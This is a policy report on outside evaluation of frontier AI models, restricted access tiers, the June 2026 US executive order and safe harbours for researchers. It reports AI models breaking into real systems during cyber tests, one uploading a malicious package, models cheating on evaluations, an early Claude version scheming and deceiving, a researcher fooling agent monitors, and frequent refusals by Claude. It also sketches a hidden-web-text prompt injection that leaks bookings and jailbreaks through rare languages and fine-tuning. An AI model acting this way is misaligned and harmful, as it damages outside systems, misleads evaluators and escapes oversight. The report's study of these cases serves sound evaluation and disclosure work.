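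METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered two versions, one that Anthropic had written by February 11 and a revision it sent METR on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinion. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow a company's argument as it changes, although it is hard to tell which changes METR prompted.

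METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report looks better in hindsight. METR doubted the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly this happening at Anthropic. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

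OpenAI also had METR check GPT-5 before releasing it in 2025. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Its answers made METR more confident, but METR had to take them largely on trust.

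The outside review of gpt-oss, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, had a narrower purpose. OpenAI had trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it, and asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers, but did not run the tests themselves. OpenAI reported that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It ran new analyses and clarified the paper, which improved the evidence for the release decision before the models were released. The timing was essential because OpenAI could not recall the models after releasing them.

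OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, using ordinary developer access with some safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and terrorist attacks, while the newer o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models often avoided false answers by refusing to answer, in up to 70% of cases on one set of tests. The results embarrassed both companies a little, which suggests that they had not agreed to praise each other. All the models were already on sale, however, and OpenAI's later improvements could have had causes other than these tests.

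### When the tests caused real break-ins

In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later said that Astra was not involved.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers might have downloaded it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according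 to CNN and The Indian Express.

Testers often want a model to attack as hard as it can, so they switch off its safeguards and tell it that nothing in the test is real. The main protection for everyone else is then the test's isolation from outside networks, which a single wrong network setting can remove. The setup error in Zero Energy suggests that government testers can make configuration mistakes too, though that one seems only to have made the test easier. Outside evaluators who receive models without safeguards need to be at least as careful as the companies. Before each test, somebody should check that the model can't reach the internet, rather than rely on the model to notice that it can.

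Giving outsiders more access would not prevent such accidents and could cause more of them, because more organisations would be running dangerous tests. But it could make accidents harder to conceal. The public learned about the Claude incidents because Anthropic chose to describe them. A victim may never notice an intrusion, or may not know that an AI was responsible. Outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents there were, or check Anthropic's judgement that its models hid nothing, unless they see the logs. The Hugging Face incident is an exception, because METR and Redwood Research investigated it, but they did so at OpenAI's invitation.

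### Fixes, corrections and confirmations

The table sorts the main cases by what they achieved.

| Who assessed what | Access | Who controlled publication | What changed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI described the flaws | OpenAI fixed two flaws | Fault fixed |
| CAISI and the UK institute: Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Trial versions of the safeguards | Anthropic described the flaws | Anthropic redesigned part of them | Fault fixed |
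| METR and others: gpt-oss method, 2025 | Draft paper, unpublished details, an hour of questions | OpenAI reported the outcome | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | Evidence improved |
| METR: Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Unredacted report | METR wrote the review | Anthropic revised the report | Claim probably corrected |
| METR: AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data and interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact | Anthropic declared its threshold met | Claim possibly corrected |
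| METR: Claude Opus 4 sabotage report, 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts | METR wrote the review | Nothing known | Claim confirmed |
| UK institute: Astra models on Zero Energy, 2026 | Models without cyber safeguards | The institute | OpenAI's rating stayed the same | Claim confirmed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: each other's models, 2025 | Developer access, some safeguards relaxed | The company that did the testing | No fix that outsiders can trace | Faults found |

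The clearest evidence is of companies fixing security flaws that outsiders found, mostly ways around safeguards, because such flaws are easy to recognise and the company can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. There is much less evidence that outsiders have led companies to change a model's reasoning or goals, which are harder to repair and to check. Some findings improve understanding without leading to an immediate repair. For example, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic managed with modest effort to disable or fool its systems for monitoring AI agents (METR, 2026).

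Corrected claims are rarer, and almost all of the examples involve METR and Anthropic. Anthropic may have had more to correct, but it has also let METR compare its private documents with its public ones, which other companies have seldom done. A company may therefore have few corrections because it hasn't let outsiders check its claims.

Outside assessors often confirm a company's conclusions, and the value of their agreement depends on whether they could have reached a different conclusion and said so. METR's agreement that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low carries some weight because METR had rejected the reasoning in the previous report. A favourable review from an assessor who has never criticised a client should carry less weight.

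### Has an assessment ever stopped a release?

There seems to be no public case of an outside assessment clearly stopping or delaying the release of a frontier model. The closest is probably Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In that test, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic published the advice, blamed much of the behaviour on a known fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and released a later version after further training. Apollo's advice may have made that training more urgent, but Anthropic had other reasons to do it.

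OpenAI did delay Astra in August 2026, but because of its own tests.

Timing explains part of this record. The UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, METR's work at Anthropic concerned research already under way, and the companies tested each other's models after release. Assessors who arrive late can warn the public but have little influence on the launch. Assessors also have no power to hold a model back, so a company that disagrees with them can release it anyway.

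Outside findings may have delayed some releases without the public knowing. An evaluator might report a serious flaw in confidence, and the company might spend two weeks fixing it, without either disclosing it. CAISI's unpublished evaluations could include several such cases, or none. Companies could clear this up by stating in each system card whether outside findings changed the model, its safeguards or the release date.

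## Deciding who may use a model, and when

When a model gets a worrying test result, tiered access gives the company options besides releasing or cancelling it. The order in which the company grants access matters because it can close a customer's account in seconds but can't recall published weights.

### From internal use to open weights

Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people use it remotely, usually over the internet. It has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by copying or modifying it. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this, since a developer has little control over software that runs on someone else's machine.

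*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: use by the developer only, staged release, a hosted website, a programming interface, downloadable weights and full openness. As release becomes more open, more outsiders can study the system, but the developer has less control over the risks.

The table applies the same idea to the steps a frontier company might take today.

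| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps proper logs | It can shut the model down, but can't undo damage an AI agent has already done |
| Government testers | Who logs in, but often not the tests themselves | It can end the access, but testers remember what they learned |
| Selected partners | Use on the developer's servers, within the limits of each contract | It can cut off a partner |
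| Vetted professionals | Prompts and answers, linked to a verified person or organisation | It can close an account and knows whose it was |
| General public | Prompts and answers, mostly through automated filters | It can tighten filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model, though banned users may return under other names |
| Anyone, through open weights | Nothing, once people run their own copies | Nothing |

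Access tiers mainly protect against misuse by customers. They help less with a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because that can happen while only staff are using it. They also depend on good security, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the tiers' restrictions.

Releasing a model is also different from making it usable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's practical access depends on the resources and technical skill a system requires, and on how useful it is to them. For example, anyone may download the weights of a very large open model, but few people own the servers to run it. A closed model with a free chat page could reach far more amateurs. A developer choosing a tier should therefore consider prices, usage limits and ease of use as well as who is officially allowed in. For open weights, it should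 assume that cloud companies will soon rent out the model to people who can't run it themselves.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose the partners, which included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations. On June 2 it announced about 150 more, bringing the total to around 200. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that partners came from over 15 countries and that each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

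According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving such organizations access first is sensible because one repair by a large supplier can protect thousands of its customers, but it also means that a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to act.

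Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version, to everyone else. Soon after, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreigners from using either model, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Such a ban is hard to apply to a service whose ordinary customers don't have to prove their nationality. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take both models offline.

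Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. In September, Anthropic again released one model in two versions, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Most people can therefore use most of the model's capabilities.

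OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had requested the limit, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to do this before a launch. The preview opened the next day to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that OpenAI had told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI also objected to making such a process permanent, saying it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

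OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. It had rated the strongest version, Sol, below Critical in cybersecurity. In September it publicly released Astra, which it rated Critical, with safeguards. The model that OpenAI rated less dangerous therefore started with the tighter restriction, probably because the government was still working out its process in June.

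OpenAI also runs a standing programme for security work, called Daybreak. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted an earlier version with Glasswing: Anthropic had admitted about 40 organisations, while OpenAI wanted to reach many more defenders by checking who they were. OpenAI now describes three levels of access:

- Standard users get general-purpose models, including Astra, with the normal safeguards.
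- Daybreak Blue is for verified defenders, including individuals. Some models refuse fewer of their requests, for instance when they analyse malware or check that a repair works.
- Daybreak Red is for approved businesses that do authorised penetration testing or develop attacks to prove that a flaw is real. They also get specialised models, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.

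An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that ensures a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. OpenAI decides on each application. Approved users must then switch Daybreak on, and they may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

At Daybreak, GPT-6 Sol refuses less for Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and both Astra models refuse less only for Red users. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's looser settings to Blue users, but has not given a date.

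Google has used restricted access too. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, ranked that model first on its index in late October, when only users Google had chosen could try it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the rules for a related scheme, which gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other important defenders early access to Gemini models for cybersecurity. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical behaviour. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, and must track how employees use it. The rules don't mention Carbon, so outsiders can't assume that its first users went through the same checks.

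### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a way for the government to see powerful models early.

Under the order, the agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order creates no power to license models or to require permission before a release.

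The 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly the time given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice. But 30 days is the maximum. The tests that decide coverage also concern only cybersecurity, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

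Only part of this is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that officials share the result with developers only "as appropriate". A company could therefore have a covered model without knowing it.

The government began to act before the framework existed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 during its June preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch. A White House official denied this, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

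Officials presented the finished framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents that day, citing sources. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant to what customers will receive but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

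The framework excludes open-weight models, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were also secret, and that smaller developers complained about not being informed. A month later, on September 9, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. One described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*.

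Critics say the result is licensing under another name. Conner's article on licensing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this case, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Both note that the government forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12, and that two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limit it disliked. On the other side, Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one without it.

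Both can be right, because a company may legally refuse a request and still have good reason to fear the consequences. OpenAI called its limited preview the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay wider release. The export controls came from a separate legal power, so rewriting the June order would not remove that threat.

### A procedure for choosing a tier

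None of these programmes is a complete template for deciding who gets access. Under a better procedure, the developer, or an official reviewing its decision, would settle five matters before any outsider uses the model.

Decisions about access start with added risk, which is how much the model increases danger beyond what people can already do with other models and ordinary tools. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra could solve the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That version therefore added a lot to what the public could already use, which justified keeping it from most people. If an open-weight model could already solve the range nine times out of ten, restricting Astra would have provided very little protection.

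Developers can abuse this comparison. Suppose each new model raises the success rate of attacks by five percentage points over the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after eight releases the rate has risen by 40 points. Developers should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best model the public could use two years earlier.

The developer should then check users' identities, more strictly where the added risk is greater. A passport can establish who someone is, but not whether a bank has hired them to attack its network. For the most dangerous functions, the developer should also confirm the person's employer and their permission to test the system, then look at how they use the model. Strict checks exclude some honest people. For example, OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for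 them.

The third matter is what has to happen before access widens. The developer should write these conditions down in advance, when it doesn't yet know which answer would suit its launch date. For a cyber model moving from vetted professionals to the public, they might be that:

- outside testers attack the public version's safeguards for four weeks without finding a trick that works on most forbidden requests
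- staff have caught any serious misuse by vetted users within a day
- partners have repaired the worst flaws that the model helped them find

The developer should also set conditions for narrowing access again, such as a certain number of confirmed attacks. Open weights need the strictest test because the developer cannot withdraw them after release. OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss before it published the weights is a good precedent.

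The fourth is a date for review. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, it said only that it aimed to widen access to the model in the future. A restriction like this can continue because nobody reconsiders it. The developer should commit to a date by which it will either widen access or publish its reasons for waiting. Letting the restriction expire automatically would be simpler, but it could put a dangerous model on sale because a busy team missed a deadline. For the riskiest functions, a missed deadline should lead to an outside review.

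People who are refused access need a way to appeal. Applicants to Daybreak can sometimes try the identity check again, but OpenAI tells them that its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success. The executive order creates no right that a rejected organisation could enforce in court.

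An applicant who is refused access should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision, and get an answer within perhaps two weeks. The company should give the general reason for the refusal, such as "we could not confirm your employer", without revealing how it spots forged documents. A security firm responding to an attack would need an answer within hours, so urgent cases should have a faster route.

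### What delay buys

Restricting a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) roughly estimates how long they have. If the gap holds for the next model, attackers without access to the restricted version will be able to download something similar six to seven months later.

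Defenders can't use all of that time. The developer has to vet them, and they then have to find the flaws, write repairs and get everyone to install them. The time to spare is:

gap − vetting time − repair time

If vetting takes one month and repair takes three (both figures are invented for this example), the defenders finish with two to three months to spare (6 − 1 − 3 = 2, and 7 − 1 − 3 = 3). The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

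| Defender | Vetting (assumed) | Repair (assumed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, vetted in advance | None | 3 months | 3 to 4 months to spare |
| Software company, vetted quickly | 1 month | 3 months | 2 to 3 months to spare |
| Software company, vetted slowly | 3 months | 3 months | 0 to 1 month to spare |
| Hospital with old equipment | 1 month | 8 months | Exposed for 2 to 3 months |

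Vetting people in advance is the easiest improvement, because the developer can do it while still training the model. Standing programmes such as Daybreak make this possible, though requiring a separate approval for each new model reduces the benefit. Faster vetting alone wouldn't solve the hospital's problem, which is slow repair. Two other parts of the June order may help. One sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws, and the other directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

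The example also suggests that a restriction is useful only for a limited time. If the model were kept from the public for a year, attackers would have an open-weight alternative after about seven months, and the restriction would then mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. A review after five months would leave time to widen access to the remaining defenders before the open-weight model arrived. GPT-5.6's thirteen-day preview was too short for most organisations to repair much, and was probably useful mainly for testing the safeguards further.

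All of this assumes that attackers have no quicker route. If somebody steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the public version's safeguards, the gap could disappear overnight. The next open-weight model could also catch up faster than earlier ones did. The US government has little influence over that because some of the leading open models are Chinese. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

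### The power to choose users

The main objection to access tiers is that they let a private company decide who gets advanced tools without answering to anyone. Through Glasswing, Anthropic could in effect choose which software makers learned first about flaws in their products, with consequences for their competitors as well as their customers. Organisations apply to Google's Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, so they enter a security programme through a sales relationship. There is no evidence that either company has used this power to reward friends or punish rivals, but an outsider would have trouble finding out if it had.

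Letting the government choose who gets access doesn't remove the problem. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The case is hypothetical, but voters couldn't tell whether it had happened as long as the list of partners is secret.

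Supporters of tiers reply that published criteria and outside review can limit the power. Daybreak shows the limits of published criteria alone. OpenAI lists the models at each level, the permitted uses and the security requirements, so applicants know much of what they need. But it also considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or a large company that is a good customer. Applicants who can't see how OpenAI applies this criterion can't show that it was applied unfairly.

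Some secrecy is justified, since fraudsters would study any full account of the checks. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that, under the federal framework, officials could keep their benchmarks classified but publish a simple test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models are under review. Companies could similarly publish what an applicant must prove but keep their methods for detecting lies confidential.

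An outside reviewer could then check whether the company follows its published criteria. The reviewer could take 100 refused applications at random and decide each one again using only those criteria. If the reviewer would have accepted three of them, the company is probably applying its rules honestly, but if the reviewer would have accepted 40, the company is using something other than the published rules to decide who gets in. The reviewer could also compare how often the company refuses its customers and its competitors, and publish the totals without naming anyone.

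This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, provided that the company doesn't choose and pay the reviewer on its own terms. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a company shouldn't be deciding who gets access at all. A reviewer can find that Anthropic applied its criteria fairly to every Glasswing applicant without being able to say whether the programme should have had 50 members or 5,000. That involves weighing the safety of those left out against the danger of letting more people in, which is a political judgement. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to settle part of this question by giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Until there is such a law, a fixed review date is probably the most practical limit on a company's power, because the company would have to defend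 each extension in public.

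## Giving independent researchers access and legal protection

Many people who study AI models have no agreement with the company that made them. A university team or a journalist usually tests a model through an ordinary customer account on standard terms. Invited evaluators such as METR can negotiate for more access, but an uninvited researcher can use only what the company sells and can lose that access without warning.

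*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists many flaws that outside researchers found in models after their release. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages for which little training text exists. Others removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the company's own service.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

Longpre and colleagues compared companies' terms of service in 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The terms are meant to deter criminals, but a scientist who checks whether a model will write hate speech also breaks them. The company can then close the scientist's account, which may also end unrelated projects that depend on the same model.

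Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. In one case, an artist helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he and his co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

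A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation, and security researchers have faced legal threats under it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted work. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

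Fear of such reactions can change what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics, or told only a few close contacts about a dangerous flaw. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start researching.

Uninvited researchers also have to pay for their own tests, whereas invited evaluators often get free credits. At a hypothetical two cents per prompt, an experiment with 100,000 prompts costs $2,000, and the researcher has to pay again to test each new model.

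A company may also change or withdraw a model after researchers have tested it. Suppose one team finds in March that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a second team gets 70% in June. If the company updated the model in between, nobody outside the company can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model got worse. If the company had withdrawn the model instead, the second team couldn't have run the experiment at all.

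### Legal and technical safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make a separate promise about each, because a researcher protected from one could still face the other.

Under a **legal safe harbour**, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats the research as authorised under computer fraud law, gives up copyright claims over bypassing technical protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

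A company can't promise researchers immunity from prosecution. In some places, it is a crime to generate certain images even to test whether a model will produce them. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of political bias doesn't clearly count as security research. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to write their own guidelines and, where appropriate, protections.

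A **technical safe harbour** protects researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and not to block a project because the results might embarrass it. It also offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. Without these commitments, a company could keep a promise not to sue and still end a study by suspending the researcher's account.

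Longpre and colleagues are most concerned with who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this themselves. A researcher about to publish something damaging to the company has little reason to rely on this protection, since the company can withdraw it after seeing the results.

### Which companies have adopted them

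Progress since 2024 has been limited. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope was somewhat unclear. Of the seven companies in the 2024 comparison, only Cohere, a smaller developer, received full credit for a legal safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

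In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that any organisation can adopt to authorise and protect good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the terms are voluntary and cover research into safety and other unexpected behaviour. Older terms protected only security research, so the new ones would fill a gap. But it isn't clear that any frontier developer has adopted them, and researchers still need to read each company's current policy before they start testing.

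### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

Software companies have long-established customs for reporting security flaws, but AI had few in October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that researchers and officials attended that month. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said there that it wasn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other businesses had built into their products.

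*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of experts, proposes three ways to address this problem: a standard form for flaw reports, company reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

An invented example shows why such a system would help. A researcher has two accounts with a travel company whose AI assistant can read web pages. She finds that a sentence hidden on a page makes the assistant reveal one account's bookings to the other. The assistant uses a model from Company A. A sensible procedure would be:

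1. **Record the flaw.** She writes down the date, the model version, the exact text and how often it worked, say 14 times out of 20. She uses only her own accounts. If she came across a real customer's data, the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose would require her to stop, report it at once and delete her copies.
2. **Find the cause.** She tries the hidden sentence on Company A's model directly. If the model ignores it, the fault is probably in the travel company's software. If the model obeys, other businesses that use it may be exposed.
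3. **Check other models.** The trick also works on a model from Company B and on an open-weight model from Company C.
4. **Tell everyone who can act.** The travel company can switch off web browsing that afternoon, while Company A may need weeks to retrain its model. She doesn't know who A's other customers are, so A has to warn them.
5. **Agree on one publication date.** Researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. If she told A on day 0 and B on day 40, and published when A's 90 days ran out, B would have had only 50 days to fix it.
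6. **Settle disagreements.** A may say the travel company caused the problem, and the travel company may blame A. *Coordinated flaw disclosure*, a framework that Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented at the workshop, includes a process for deciding such disputes.
7. **Test the repairs and publish.** She repeats the 20 attempts on each product. Company C can release a corrected model but can't make people stop using the old one, so she may have to leave the exact sentence out of her paper.

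She also needs permission from four companies. If B has no safe harbour, she could lose an account because of the third step, and she might decide not to check B's model. A central coordinator could take over steps 4 to 6, which would especially help a student whose emails the companies might ignore.

### Who can refuse an applicant

A safe harbour protects researchers who already have access. Those who need free credits or deeper access to the model usually have to apply, and who reviews the applications affects which research gets done.

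| Route | Who can refuse | What the researcher gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company research programme | The company | Credits, and sometimes deeper access | The company can favour researchers it likes |
| Independent panel | The panel, but the company may choose who sits on it | Use of closed models through the panel's accounts | A panel that answers for misuse may avoid risky projects |
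| Publicly funded computing | The public body that runs it | Computing time or credits | A company's terms still apply to its own models |
| Open weights | Nobody, once the weights are public, though a licence may set conditions | The model itself | It may differ from the models most people use |

Company programmes are the simplest to run, and their staff know which kinds of access are safe. But Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting access. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, so they couldn't correct a mistake or appeal.

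With an independent panel, a university or non-profit would review the proposals instead. Meta has tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as an intermediary. For AI, Longpre and colleagues suggest giving each partner organisation its own access keys. Each partner could admit researchers without asking the company, but the company could trace any misuse to the partner, which would be responsible for it. The panel will not be truly independent if the company picks only friendly universities as partners and leaves out its critics.

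The main American example of publicly funded computing is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which distributes resources including credits from AI developers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it also help choose the partners for independent review. Public funding solves the cost problem, but a researcher with free credits can still lose an account for breaking the developer's terms of service.

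### Article 40: a legal right to data

A law can also decide who gets access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was written with social media in mind, but it is probably the best test so far of whether a legal right to access works.

For data that anyone can see, such as public posts, researchers apply directly to the company. For internal data, they first have to persuade a regulator that they qualify as "vetted researchers". According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish regulator, applicants must show that they:

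- belong to a research organisation
- are independent of commercial interests
- have disclosed who funds the research
- can keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data they have asked for, for the period they have asked for
- will study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, or companies' measures against them
- will publish the results free of charge

Researchers outside the EU can qualify too, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains, provided that they study risks within it.

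Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to their own country's coordinator, but it gives only a preliminary opinion. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's.

If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. Article 40 lets the company ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that the company can appeal the request under Irish law. The two sides may go to mediation. The regulator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

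The procedure for internal data opened in late October 2025, and the early results are poor. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on the first day for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the team's three members had taken part in a detailed pilot of the procedure. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven criteria. The team failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because the regulator accepts documents only in English and Irish and theirs were in another language. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence, their security, why they needed the data and what they would publish.

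Some of this was the team's fault, as they admit, and some was bad timing, since the regulator published its guidance after they had applied. Their main advice is to treat an application as a legal case brought by the whole university, with help from its lawyers, data protection staff and security staff. That will be much easier for a rich university than for a small charity.

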